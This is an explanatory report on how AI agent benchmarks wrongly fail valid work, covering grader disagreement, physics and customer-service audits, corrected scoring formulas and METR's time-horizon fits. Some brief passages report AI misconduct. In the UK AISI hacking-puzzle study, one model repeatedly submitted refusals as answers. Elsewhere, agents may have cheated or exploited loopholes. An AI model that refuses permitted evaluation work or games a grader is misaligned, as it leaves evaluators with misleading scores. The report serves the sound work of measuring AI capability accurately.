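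When two verdicts on the same patch differ, one must be wrong. These errors mostly average out over many tasks, and Shahidi and colleagues found that repetition explained almost none of the variation in scores, while the choice of grader explained 11% to 24%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the agents about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 did but ranked them in the same order. Either GPT-5.5 was rejecting valid work or Claude was accepting invalid work, and the comparison alone is not enough to tell which.

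A pass threshold chosen for one grader therefore doesn't suit another. Shahidi and colleagues recommend keeping the same grader, or resetting the threshold whenever the grader changes.

### Criteria that fit only one approach

JudgeEval can show when a judge misapplies a rubric, but it can't detect a rubric with the wrong criteria, because its human graders used the same criteria as the judge. If a criterion rules out a valid approach, the human grader and the model both mark that approach as failing, and JudgeEval counts the model's verdict as correct.

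PaperBench's criteria can be very specific. One leaf requires the agent to sort a reward into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. This is reasonable in a replication if the paper gives those details, since the paper is the specification. But a judge that read the criterion literally would unfairly fail an agent that got the same bins by a different calculation. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

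Tolerances can also be too narrow. PaperBench states that agents get a reasonable margin of error and need only match the general trends. But one Result Match leaf requires that removing part of a method lower the average F1 for every combination of model, dataset and training setup. If there were nine combinations and chance independently reversed the result in each 5% of the time, a sound replication would fail the leaf about 37% of the time.

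The problem is worse in Idea2Plan because the plan comes before the research, so several plans can be equally good. Huang and colleagues tried to limit the rubric questions to what any reasonable plan should include, but a language model wrote them from the published paper. One idea was to measure how much worse a model's answers become after a jailbreak, an attack that gets it past its safety rules. One rubric question was whether the plan analyzes how this decline depends on task difficulty. The idea never mentions difficulty, and a plan by GPT-5 failed that question.

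Eight researchers each reviewed one rubric, rating whether its questions covered the essentials of a plan, and every part averaged at least 4 out of 5. But a rubric can cover the essentials and still include requirements that a good plan could leave out.

An agent can also lose points for valid extra work. On Meta's additional benchmarks, agents that put in more effort scored higher overall but did worse on a check for changes beyond the reference patch. Shahidi and colleagues consider this penalty fair for unwarranted changes but unfair for useful work missing from the reference.

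### The audit of FrontierPhysics

The clearest evidence on how these errors affect agents in research tasks comes from *FrontierPhysics*. Its 56 tasks are based on 42 physicists' own projects. The agent receives a short brief, does the research, and submits numerical results and a paper. A program checks the numbers. A reviewer agent, a language model with access to the files and the record of the run, then grades the work against a rubric.

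Some of the rubric's criteria are "blockers", and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them and every numerical test. The remaining criteria measure quality. Each gets 0, 1 or 2 points, and

score = 100 × Σ*ws* / (2 Σ*w*)

where *s* is the number of points and *w* the weight of each criterion. The score of an attempt that fails a test or a blocker is zero. One wrong verdict on a blocker can therefore turn a 90 into a 0, whereas in PaperBench it would cost only that leaf's share.

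Task authors and a team of physicists read all 168 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, three for each task. The graders had passed 25 (14.9%). The physicists found nine more that should have passed, which raises the pass rate to 34 out of 168 (20.2%). The graders had failed 26% of the valid attempts, although only 6% of their 143 failing grades were wrong. The published total is nine false negatives, but the published list of attempts contains ten, so the corrected pass rate could be 20.8%.

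The reviewer agent's grading accounted for one of the nine errors. In that case, the paper gave the correct energy for lithium sticking to graphene, but the software that read the PDF dropped the minus sign. The other eight came from the design of the tasks, such as unclear instructions, tests that contradicted the instructions, or tolerances that were too strict. One task asked for a grid of calculations so large that a correct program hit a run-time error. In another case, the grader penalized an agent over an ambiguous convention. Most of the errors came from two tasks, each with false negatives on all three attempts.

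The physicists also found grading errors that didn't change the result. In a battery-modeling task, the reviewer agent penalized all three attempts for leaving out measured curves that the task's rules forbade them to download. The attempts failed anyway because their models didn't work at other currents and temperatures. A better agent could get the physics right and fail only because of the missing curves.

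### The re-grading study behind it

*FrontierPhysics* cites a much more extreme result in support of its own. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six benchmarks of questions with definite final answers. The physicists examined 152 failures from three of these benchmarks, which use questions from public sources, and attributed only four to the model.

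Some graders rejected correct answers that differed from the stored answer only by simple algebra. One question in PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), which equals the stored answer, √6*P*/18, but the rule that compared the two expressions gave the model zero.

The table shows the changes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on five of the benchmarks. The last column multiplies each score by the number of questions.

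| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before and after | Average number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5%, 90.2% | 27, 79 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0%, 94.6% | 13, 70 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0%, 92.1% | 83, 76 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 96, 91 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 31, 43 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the model got credit for far more answers after Ansari and colleagues replaced the rule-based graders with a language-model judge, so the old graders had clearly been rejecting correct work. On HLE-Physics, the number of accepted answers fell slightly, so the higher score came from removing questions, many of which were ambiguous or had a wrong stored answer. On CMT-Benchmark, the judge stayed the same, but experts repaired 29 of the questions.

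As *FrontierPhysics* notes, both studies found correct work among the failures, but their rates are not comparable. In the three public-source benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, where faulty graders are most likely to turn up, whereas the physicists at *FrontierPhysics* read every attempt. A long research project also gives an agent many more chances to make a real mistake than a textbook problem does. For research tasks, the 6% from *FrontierPhysics* is the better estimate of how many failing grades are wrong, though it comes from one model and one suite.

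### Remedies and their measured effects

A reference solution can make a judge too strict, so one option is to remove it. Shahidi and colleagues tried this on 51 tasks, mainly to test whether their quality checks would catch a bad grader. The judge passed 64% to 73% of attempts with the reference patch, depending on the model that wrote them, and 90% to 100% without it. Some of the extra passes were probably valid work, but a grader that passes nearly everything can hardly tell good agents from bad ones.

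Testing the judge on submissions of known quality is safer. On 142 tasks, Meta's grader passed the merged patch every time and never passed an empty change or a patch from another task. It passed 8% to 28% of patches that contained only the first half of the changed files. *FrontierPhysics* ran a similar test on 33 tasks, in which the authors' own papers and manuscripts scored 96.2% on average. Passing a reference solution does not show that the grader would accept a different approach.

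Regrading with a model from another company can help identify verdicts worth checking. *FrontierPhysics* used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol had reviewed. The table covers the attempts that had passed the numerical tests, where the reviewer decides the outcome.

| Attempts by | Same verdict | Only Claude passed | Only GPT passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 of 53 | 3 | 2 |
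| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 of 67 | 8 | 1 |

*FrontierPhysics* concludes that Claude is more lenient toward its own model family. The figures would look the same if GPT-5.6 Sol were too strict with Claude's work, and the human audit can't rule this out because it covered only GPT-6 Astra's attempts. Someone who knows the physics would have to read the nine disputed attempts to determine which explanation is right.

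PaperBench also tested a cheaper way to grade, merging the lower levels of a rubric so that the judge scored whole branches at once. For one submission this cut the cost to a tenth and barely changed the score, but it worked poorly in other cases. PaperBench Code-Dev, a reduced version of the benchmark, drops the Execution and Result Match leaves. A crashed script then doesn't lower the agent's score, but the whole score depends on the type of leaf that the judge grades least accurately.

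Repairing the tasks had the best-documented effect. The *FrontierPhysics* team fixed the faults that the physicists had found and reran or regraded the affected attempts. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate at the same effort setting was then 19.6%, close to the 20.2% from the manual correction. This required people who had done the original research to read every attempt.

Few benchmark developers check their graders this thoroughly. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the true share in the field could be lower. Like F1, even a good agreement figure doesn't show whether the errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong failures. Developers who have already graded a sample by hand could publish the numbers of wrong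 passes and wrong failures for each type of criterion with almost no extra work.

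## How wrongly failed runs are found and re-scored

Having experts read every attempt, as the physicists did for *FrontierPhysics*, is too expensive for most benchmarks, so evaluators usually start with cheaper checks to decide which attempts a person should read.

### The procedure

The usual order is as follows.

1. Run the reference solution through the grader, in the same environment that the agents will use. If it fails, either the solution or the grader is wrong.
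2. Ask people who haven't seen the reference solution to attempt the task. They notice missing instructions, and some will solve it in a way the author did not expect.
3. Run several agents, and flag the tasks that all of them fail or that the stronger ones fail more often.
4. Read the transcripts of failed attempts on those tasks and decide whether any contain valid work.
5. Correct the grader and re-grade the saved submissions.
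6. Publish the old and new scores, with a list of the changed tasks and the reason for each change.

Only the first two steps can happen before any agent has tried the task. This is one reason evaluators often find faults in benchmarks already in wide use. Another is that wrongly failed attempts are hard to find while agents are weak.

### Why the errors surface late

Let *p* and *r* again be the true pass rate and the false-negative rate, and assume for simplicity that the grader never passes invalid work. Out of all attempts, a share *pr* are valid but failed, and a share 1 − *p* are invalid and rightly failed. Therefore

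share of failing grades that are wrong = *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

The table applies this to a grader that fails 10% of valid work. The last column gives the chance that someone who reads ten randomly chosen failures will see at least one wrong grade.

| True pass rate | Failing grades per 100 attempts | Wrong ones | Share wrong | Chance of seeing one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 2 | 2% | 22% |
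| 50% | 55 | 5 | 9% | 61% |
| 80% | 28 | 8 | 29% | 97% |
| 90% | 19 | 9 | 47% | Over 99% |

A careful reader who checks ten failed runs from a weak agent will probably find a real mistake in each and conclude that the grader works. But when the same grader scores a strong agent, nearly half of the runs it fails should have passed.

Real audits fit this pattern. The graders for *FrontierPhysics* and CORE-Bench rejected fairly similar shares of valid work. But 6% of the failing grades were wrong in *FrontierPhysics*, where the agent seldom succeeded, compared with 80% in CORE-Bench, where it nearly always did.

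The formula treats *r* as the same for every task, but faults tend to cluster in a few tasks. If the grader for a very hard task rejects everything, it rejects no valid work until some agent can do the task, so the fault can go unnoticed for years.

### Flagging suspicious tasks

The simplest warning sign is a task that no agent ever passes, which Anthropic also recommends looking for. This sign is less reliable for tasks meant to be beyond current models, which are common in tests of autonomy.

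A second warning sign is a task whose results run against overall ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a statistical basis for it. If a benchmark measures a single ability, and the total score captures everything the results reveal about that ability, the results should follow the Rasch model:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

Here *a* is the agent's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. In this model, a more able agent is always more likely to pass, so results on one task should not correlate negatively with results on another or with the total score. A negative correlation is a reason to check the task.

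*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that one question in the multiple-choice test MMLU had a correlation of 0.84, while two had correlations near or below zero. Some otherwise strong models got those two wrong. Some questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version, also had poor correlations even though experts had reviewed them.

This check doesn't work on tasks that every agent fails, because there is no variation to correlate, so evaluators have to look for such tasks separately. It will also miss a grader that rejects 10% of valid work at random, because stronger agents still pass more often. With only 13 models, a task unrelated to ability will often show a correlation anywhere between −0.55 and 0.55 by chance. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses such flags to guide review rather than as proof of a defect.

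*BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions, then had experts review questions at both extremes of model performance, including the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly. The experts voted to remove two questions and revise 19, which left 359 for scoring. Single questions like these are much quicker to review than a day-long agent run.

Language models can also look for faults in the task itself, without waiting for results. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which has a model compare a task's files and look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, it found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, it found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified, at a total cost of under $15.

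*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar tool to 168 benchmarks and reported critical faults in more than a quarter of the tasks. Excluding the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. That gain alone doesn't show that the flags were right, because excluding any hard tasks raises the average.

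### The τ-Bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues' audit of the airline part of τ-bench is the best-documented test of flagging runs and reading them. τ-bench is a customer-service suite, so its error rate may not carry over to research or autonomy tasks, though the method does. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted the 50 tasks.

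Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. They used what they found to write a rubric for two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each attempt, the rubric has the model check the following in order:

- The grader marked the attempt as a failure.
- The agent obeyed the written policy.
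- The agent reasonably did what the customer asked.
- The answer key contradicts the policy or the database, or accepts only one reading of an ambiguous request.

The model reports a benchmark fault only if all four are true, and it must cite evidence from the transcript. Kirgis and colleagues then checked the results by hand to produce their list of 25 faulty tasks. In two of them, a data-type error made the grader fail correct actions. In another, the seat-upgrade tool changed only the price. Several answer keys required a cancellation that the policy forbade, so the grader failed agents that obeyed the policy.

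The study measures performance with pass^5, the chance that an agent passes a task in all five attempts, averaged over tasks. Small grading errors compound under this measure. If a grader randomly rejects 10% of valid work, even a perfect agent has a pass^5 of 59%.

The models' average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 that remained after the exclusions. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by about half.

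Nearly all of the rise from 20.8% to 40.0% comes from dropping 25 of the 50 tasks. The first score is equivalent to 10.4 tasks and the second to 10, so the agents had earned almost nothing on the excluded tasks. Removing any 25 tasks with such low scores would have nearly doubled the average, whether they were faulty or merely hard. Correcting the grades on the excluded tasks would have shown how much valid work the grader had rejected. The conclusion about hidden capability assumes that the agents would have done as well on repaired versions of the faulty tasks as on the others, which is plausible but untested.

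After finishing their own audit, Kirgis and colleagues learned that a team at Amazon had already audited the same tasks by hand. The table shows how far the Amazon audit and the two language models agree with Kirgis and colleagues' labels.

| Auditor | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks caught, of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, of 25 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
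| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Since half the tasks were faulty, flagging all 50 would give a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.50 and a recall of 1. GPT-5 did only moderately better, flagging almost half of the sound tasks. Both models are useful for making a shortlist, but an evaluator who excluded every task they flagged would discard many sound ones.

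The labels are uncertain. The two human teams found almost the same number of faulty tasks but agreed on only 41 of the 50. Claude flagged all four tasks that only the Amazon team had called faulty, so some of its apparent false alarms may be real faults. But Kirgis and colleagues did their manual check after the models' first pass, which may have made the models' recall look better than it was.

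### Reading thousands of transcripts

A transcript can also show that something other than the grader caused a failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking puzzles, with nine models each attempting every puzzle ten times. The Institute's researchers read a sample of failed attempts at ten puzzles and noted anything that suggested a bug or a poor set-up. They then wrote programs to count those features in more of the transcripts.

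One of these checks searched for very short transcripts, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none. But about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model was submitting its refusals as answers, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other models gave up partway, saying the puzzle was impossible or asking the user for help.

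None of these were false negatives, because the attempts contained no answer to re-grade. The Institute mentions "spurious failure" as a possible term for a failure that slightly more effort in setting up the agent would prevent. By this definition, there would be many more spurious failures than false negatives.

The researchers acknowledge that their manual review used no sampling procedure that could bound how common each problem was. Better tools now exist for checking transcripts in bulk, including Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with the company Meridian Labs. NIST, the US standards agency, contributed to a joint paper on how to design and validate such checks.

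### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent these faults with a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. They wrote it after studying 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards. Its three parts cover the task, the grader and the published report. This table lists the items most relevant to false negatives.

| What the checklist asks for | Fault it should catch |
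|---|---|
| Someone has verified the reference answers | The answer key is wrong |
| Someone has confirmed that each task is solvable | No agent could pass |
| An automatic solver completes every task | The grader rejects even the intended solution |
| The developers have looked into odd results, such as easy tasks that agents always fail | A bug that only test runs reveal |
| Text matching accepts equivalent wording and extra words | A correct answer differs from the stored one |
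| Someone has checked the software tests for correctness | A test fails valid code |
| Tests give the same result every time | A valid attempt fails by chance |
| The stored results include every state that a successful agent could reach | The agent used another valid method |

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, OSWorld and τ-bench. They found faulty tasks in seven, faulty graders in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

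Most of the errors Zhu and colleagues measured made agents look better than they were. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the correct response to many requests was to leave the database unchanged. The one underestimate among their main findings was in OSWorld, where 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. They report that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. But 13 is 28% of 46, so the score could have fallen that much only if the agent deserved to pass every broken task.

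The checklist is only as reliable as the inspection behind each answer. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for verified answers, solvable tasks and a complete set of correct final states, largely because its paper described manual checks. Kirgis and colleagues later judged half of τ-bench's airline tasks faulty. OSWorld also got full marks for its final states, yet the audit of computer-use benchmarks found eight valid solutions that OSWorld's checks had rejected. The checklist lists the right questions, but finding faults still requires running the tasks and reading the results.

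### Why reading only failures raises scores

Most of the audits described so far started from failures, so they could raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI chose its first set of SWE-bench tasks because a model kept failing them, and the rubric for τ-bench stops at the first attempt that passed.

Reviewing only the failed runs can move the score away from the truth. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 attempts are valid. The grader fails three of the valid attempts and passes 14 of the 70 invalid ones, for a score of 41%. Someone who reads only the failures will find the three errors and raise the score to 44%, although the true score is 30%.

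τ-bench shows that this is a practical concern, because the same suite failed agents that followed the policy and passed an agent that did nothing. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues was designed to find only the first kind of error. Their 40.0% may therefore still include some undeserved passes.

Developers also have a motive to audit selectively. If a company reviews its own model's failed runs but not a competitor's, its model will do better in the comparison even if every correction is right.

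The remedy is to sample passes and failures at random and judge both in the same way. Let *g* be the score from the grader, *a* the share of sampled passes that turn out to be invalid, and *b* the share of sampled failures that turn out to be valid. Then

corrected pass rate = *g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)*b*

In the example, *g* is 41%, *a* is 14/41 and *b* is 3/59, which gives the true rate of 30%. If the auditor instead samples 50 passes and 50 failures from a much larger set of attempts with these error rates, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way. Reading 60 random failures and finding no errors would support the claim that fewer than about 5% of failing grades are wrong. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if several come from the same faulty task. Sampling from many tasks reduces this problem.

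The reader also shouldn't know which attempts passed. A reader who sees a failing grade will tend to look for a mistake and may find one in a valid solution, while one looking for unfair failures may be too generous. Hiding the verdict can take some work, because test results or messages at the end of a transcript often reveal it. Kirgis and colleagues say they withheld the result from their two models, but the first question in the published rubric is whether the attempt failed.

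Reviewers can also check a random sample of tasks. Zhu and colleagues give the example of BIRD, a suite in which agents write database queries, where a re-check of 500 randomly chosen tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They correct an agent's score by assuming that every wrong reference query reverses the verdict. This would raise a score of 30% to about 35%, but it is probably too generous to a weak agent, whose answer may be wrong even when the reference is also wrong.

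Random audits are a slow way to find faulty tasks when agents are weak, because most of the failures a reader sees will be real. It makes sense to use flags to find tasks to repair, and a separate random sample to estimate how wrong the scores are.

### When the benchmark changes

Repairing a benchmark makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If a developer tests last year's model on the original version and this year's on the repaired one, part of the apparent progress comes from the repairs. Someone who only wants to track change over time might prefer to leave the faults alone. El Filali and Bedar (2026) make the related point in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the trend matters more than the absolute score when developers test whether an update has broken their system.

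A constant grading fault can still distort the trend in scores. If a grader fails 10% of valid work, progress from a true pass rate of 20% to 90% will appear as progress from 18% to 81%, because the error grows from two points to nine. Even when the trend is reliable, the absolute score matters for decisions that depend on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

How much work it takes to restore the comparison depends on the repair.

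| Repair | How to update the old scores |
|---|---|
| Drop a faulty task | Recalculate from the results for each task |
| Correct the grader | Re-grade the saved submissions |
| Change the instructions or the environment | Run the old agents again |

Dropping a task takes the least work, but it shrinks the benchmark and may remove the hardest tasks. Going from 50 tasks to 25, as in the τ-bench study, increases the statistical uncertainty of an average by about 40% if the tasks vary as much as before. *BioEVAL* withholds its 19 questionable items from scoring for now and plans to restore them after experts revise them, which will require another comparison between versions.

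Re-grading is possible only if someone has kept the agents' files or a copy of the final environment. Rerunning old agents may be impossible once a company has withdrawn the model. Benchmark developers can reduce these problems by numbering each version, publishing results for every task and saving the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend a public register of known faults in each benchmark, since reports of them are now scattered across papers, blog posts and social media.

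## What rejected solutions do to scores, rankings and time horizons

If a fraction *f* of a benchmark's tasks reject every attempt, even a perfect agent scores only 1 − *f*, the benchmark's score ceiling. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR notes that scores on many benchmarks eventually reach a ceiling, when the only unsolved tasks left are subtly broken, unfair or mislabeled. Agents can sometimes exceed an apparent ceiling, because a task that rejects most valid solutions may still accept a lucky or memorized one, as probably happened on SWE-bench Pro.

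Tasks that no agent can pass also shrink the gaps between agents' scores. If a share *f* of the tasks is broken, an agent that solves a share *p* of the sound tasks scores (1 − *f*)*p*. With 10% of the tasks broken, agents that solve 97% and 93% of the sound tasks score 87.3% and 83.7%. The second agent fails more than twice as often as the first on sound tasks, but its published failure rate is only 28% higher.

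Random rejections of valid work make agents harder to compare than broken tasks, where the grader always rejects valid work. Broken tasks add no noise, so an evaluator can make up for 10% of tasks being broken with a suite that is 11% larger. Random rejections add noise, and they do the most harm when agents are strong. If a grader rejects a random 10% of valid attempts, telling an agent with a true success rate of 97% from one at 93% with the same confidence takes about 3.2 times as many attempts as with a perfect grader. Telling 60% from 56% takes only 1.3 times as many. Giving agents several tries and keeping the best result removes most random rejections but doesn't fix broken tasks.

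### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR runs each agent several times on each task and compares its success rate with the time the task takes a skilled human. It then fits a logistic curve, described in METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions. With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The slope is in logits per doubling of task length, where a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Fitting finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's passes and failures most likely.

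An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or 1.386 logits. With a slope of 0.6, the agent reaches those odds on tasks 2.31 doublings shorter than *h*, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. This slope is realistic, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% and 80% horizons of about 162 and 30 minutes imply a slope just under 0.6.

Suppose an agent has a true 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, and the grader rejects 10% of the agent's valid attempts at every task length. The observed success rate is then 0.9 times the true one. To score 50%, the agent needs a true success rate of 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, so its measured 50% horizon is 0.37 doublings shorter than its true one. To score 80%, it needs a true rate of 88.9%, which shortens its measured 80% horizon by 1.16 doublings.

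| Success rate | True crossing | Observed crossing | Observed as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 3 hours 5 minutes | 77% |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 22 minutes | 45% |
| 90% | 19 minutes | None | – |

The 80% crossing moves further because the curve is flatter near the top, where gaining a few points requires much shorter tasks. The 90% crossing disappears because no task is short enough for the agent to score 90%. METR gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one of its reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon.

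### How the fitted curve responds to rejected work

METR's published horizons can move differently from these crossings because an ordinary logistic curve has to approach 100% success on very short tasks. A steep curve gives failures on easy tasks a probability near zero, so if the data contain such failures, the best fit is a flatter curve. This lowers the 80% horizon but can raise the 50% horizon.

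False negatives on short tasks can make a strong model look more capable by the headline measure, the 50% time horizon. In its March 2026 note, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR attributes those failures to slips by the model, not to the graders, but wrongly rejected solutions would affect the fit in the same way. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because it was closest to the limit of the suite, where few long tasks constrain the curve.

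METR also tried a curve that levels off at a 99.5% success rate, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. A lower ceiling could account for random false negatives, but it would also include the agent's real mistakes. Measuring how far rejected valid work has moved a time horizon requires correcting the grades and refitting the curve.

The fit also weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, which is METR's term for a group of similar tasks. If a fault in shared grading code affects all 16 tasks in a family, it counts as much as faults in four tasks that are each the only one in their family.

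### Removing seven tasks from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation

METR did this kind of refit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its researchers read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint of the model and found that some were real failures, but others came from tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. METR identified seven problematic tasks in its suite of 170 and refitted the curve without them.

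The 50% horizon rose 28%, from 162 to 208 minutes. The original estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes, so METR called the change relatively small and did not alter its risk assessment. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same percentage, so the comparison between the two models did not materially change.

Only 4% of the tasks produced this shift. A few tasks can matter that much because many of the others are too short or too long to give much information about where an agent's success rate crosses 50%. METR found an even stronger example with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, which has five tasks in the current suite. METR thinks the model's high scores on them are legitimate.

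The 28% increase doesn't measure grader error alone, because at least some of it came from tasks where the agent lacked a necessary tool and so produced no valid work for a grader to reject. METR also calls the procedure "highly biased" because the researchers looked only at failed runs, which left in tasks that agents could pass too easily. METR expects that removing the remaining spurious failures would raise the horizon somewhat further.

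METR also estimated the longest horizon the suite could measure by building a composite agent that matches the best result of any real agent on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks. No real agent would get close to this with one attempt per task, because the composite takes the luckiest result each time and may include runs in which an agent cheated.

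Removing the same seven tasks raised the composite's horizon by about 56%, twice the increase for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This is consistent with a score ceiling, because the composite fails so few other tasks that faulty ones make up a larger share of its failures. It also suggests that an error that seems tolerable for today's model could be serious for a much stronger model on the same suite.

### The Time Horizon 1.1 revision

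In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also updated 53 tasks. Of these, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long they take humans, and 13 got both. Scoring errors were only one reason for the removals and new definitions.

Some estimates rose and others fell. The third column below comes from a separate test in which METR ran the old tasks on the new evaluation software.

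| Model | Old suite | Old tasks, new software | New suite, new software | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | Not tested | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | Not tested | 3.5 min | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | Not tested | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | 320 min | +11% |

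METR attributes these changes mainly to the different set of tasks and to chance, with a smaller contribution from the software. It does not isolate the effect of repaired graders, so it would be wrong to credit the changes to them. Some repairs closed loopholes, which lowers scores, and new estimates of human time can change a time horizon without changing any grade. Repairs that stop graders from rejecting valid work can only raise a model's pass rate, so the drop for GPT-4 is especially hard to explain that way. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

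To measure the effect of the graders alone, METR would have to re-grade the old submissions with the new scoring code and refit the curve, without changing the tasks or human times. GPT-5's 55% increase does not clearly confirm the earlier 28% increase from removing seven tasks, because METR does not say whether it later removed or repaired those seven.

The revision also lowered METR's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023. So replacing and repairing tasks can change the apparent speed of progress as well as individual scores.

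### Where the suite stands now

Within weeks, the larger suite was nearly saturated, as Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra reported a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and explained that strong models had become very hard to tell apart. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A handful of long tasks determines the estimate in this range, so the result could change a great deal if the graders for even one or two of them reject valid work.

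METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Human graders avoid the brittleness of grading code, but a low score from them depends on how well they recognize good work that differs from their own.

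Grading errors can also distort the human times used to calculate time horizons. METR gives people and agents the same instructions and scoring program, and it averages only the times of people who passed (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). If the grader rejects someone's valid solution, that person's time is left out of the average. If it rejects everyone, METR has to use an expert's estimate instead. METR uses such estimates for 29% of the tasks, though in many cases the reason may be that the task was too long or difficult to test on people. In METR's analysis, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time.

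*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects the results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the grader wrongly rejected some of those attempts, this correction is too large. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend was much more stable than the horizons.

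Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take them 30, so a small change in a weaker model's pass rate can shift its time horizon a lot. If the slope in this range were 0.2 instead of 0.6, a 10% false-negative rate would reduce the estimated 50% time horizon to 46% of its true value. This may partly explain why GPT-4's estimates changed so much.

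### Grading errors that changed leaderboards

The clearest evidence about rankings comes from *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026). Without running any agents, Liu examined the published records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), by Kapoor and colleagues, and of the leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service suite τ-bench.

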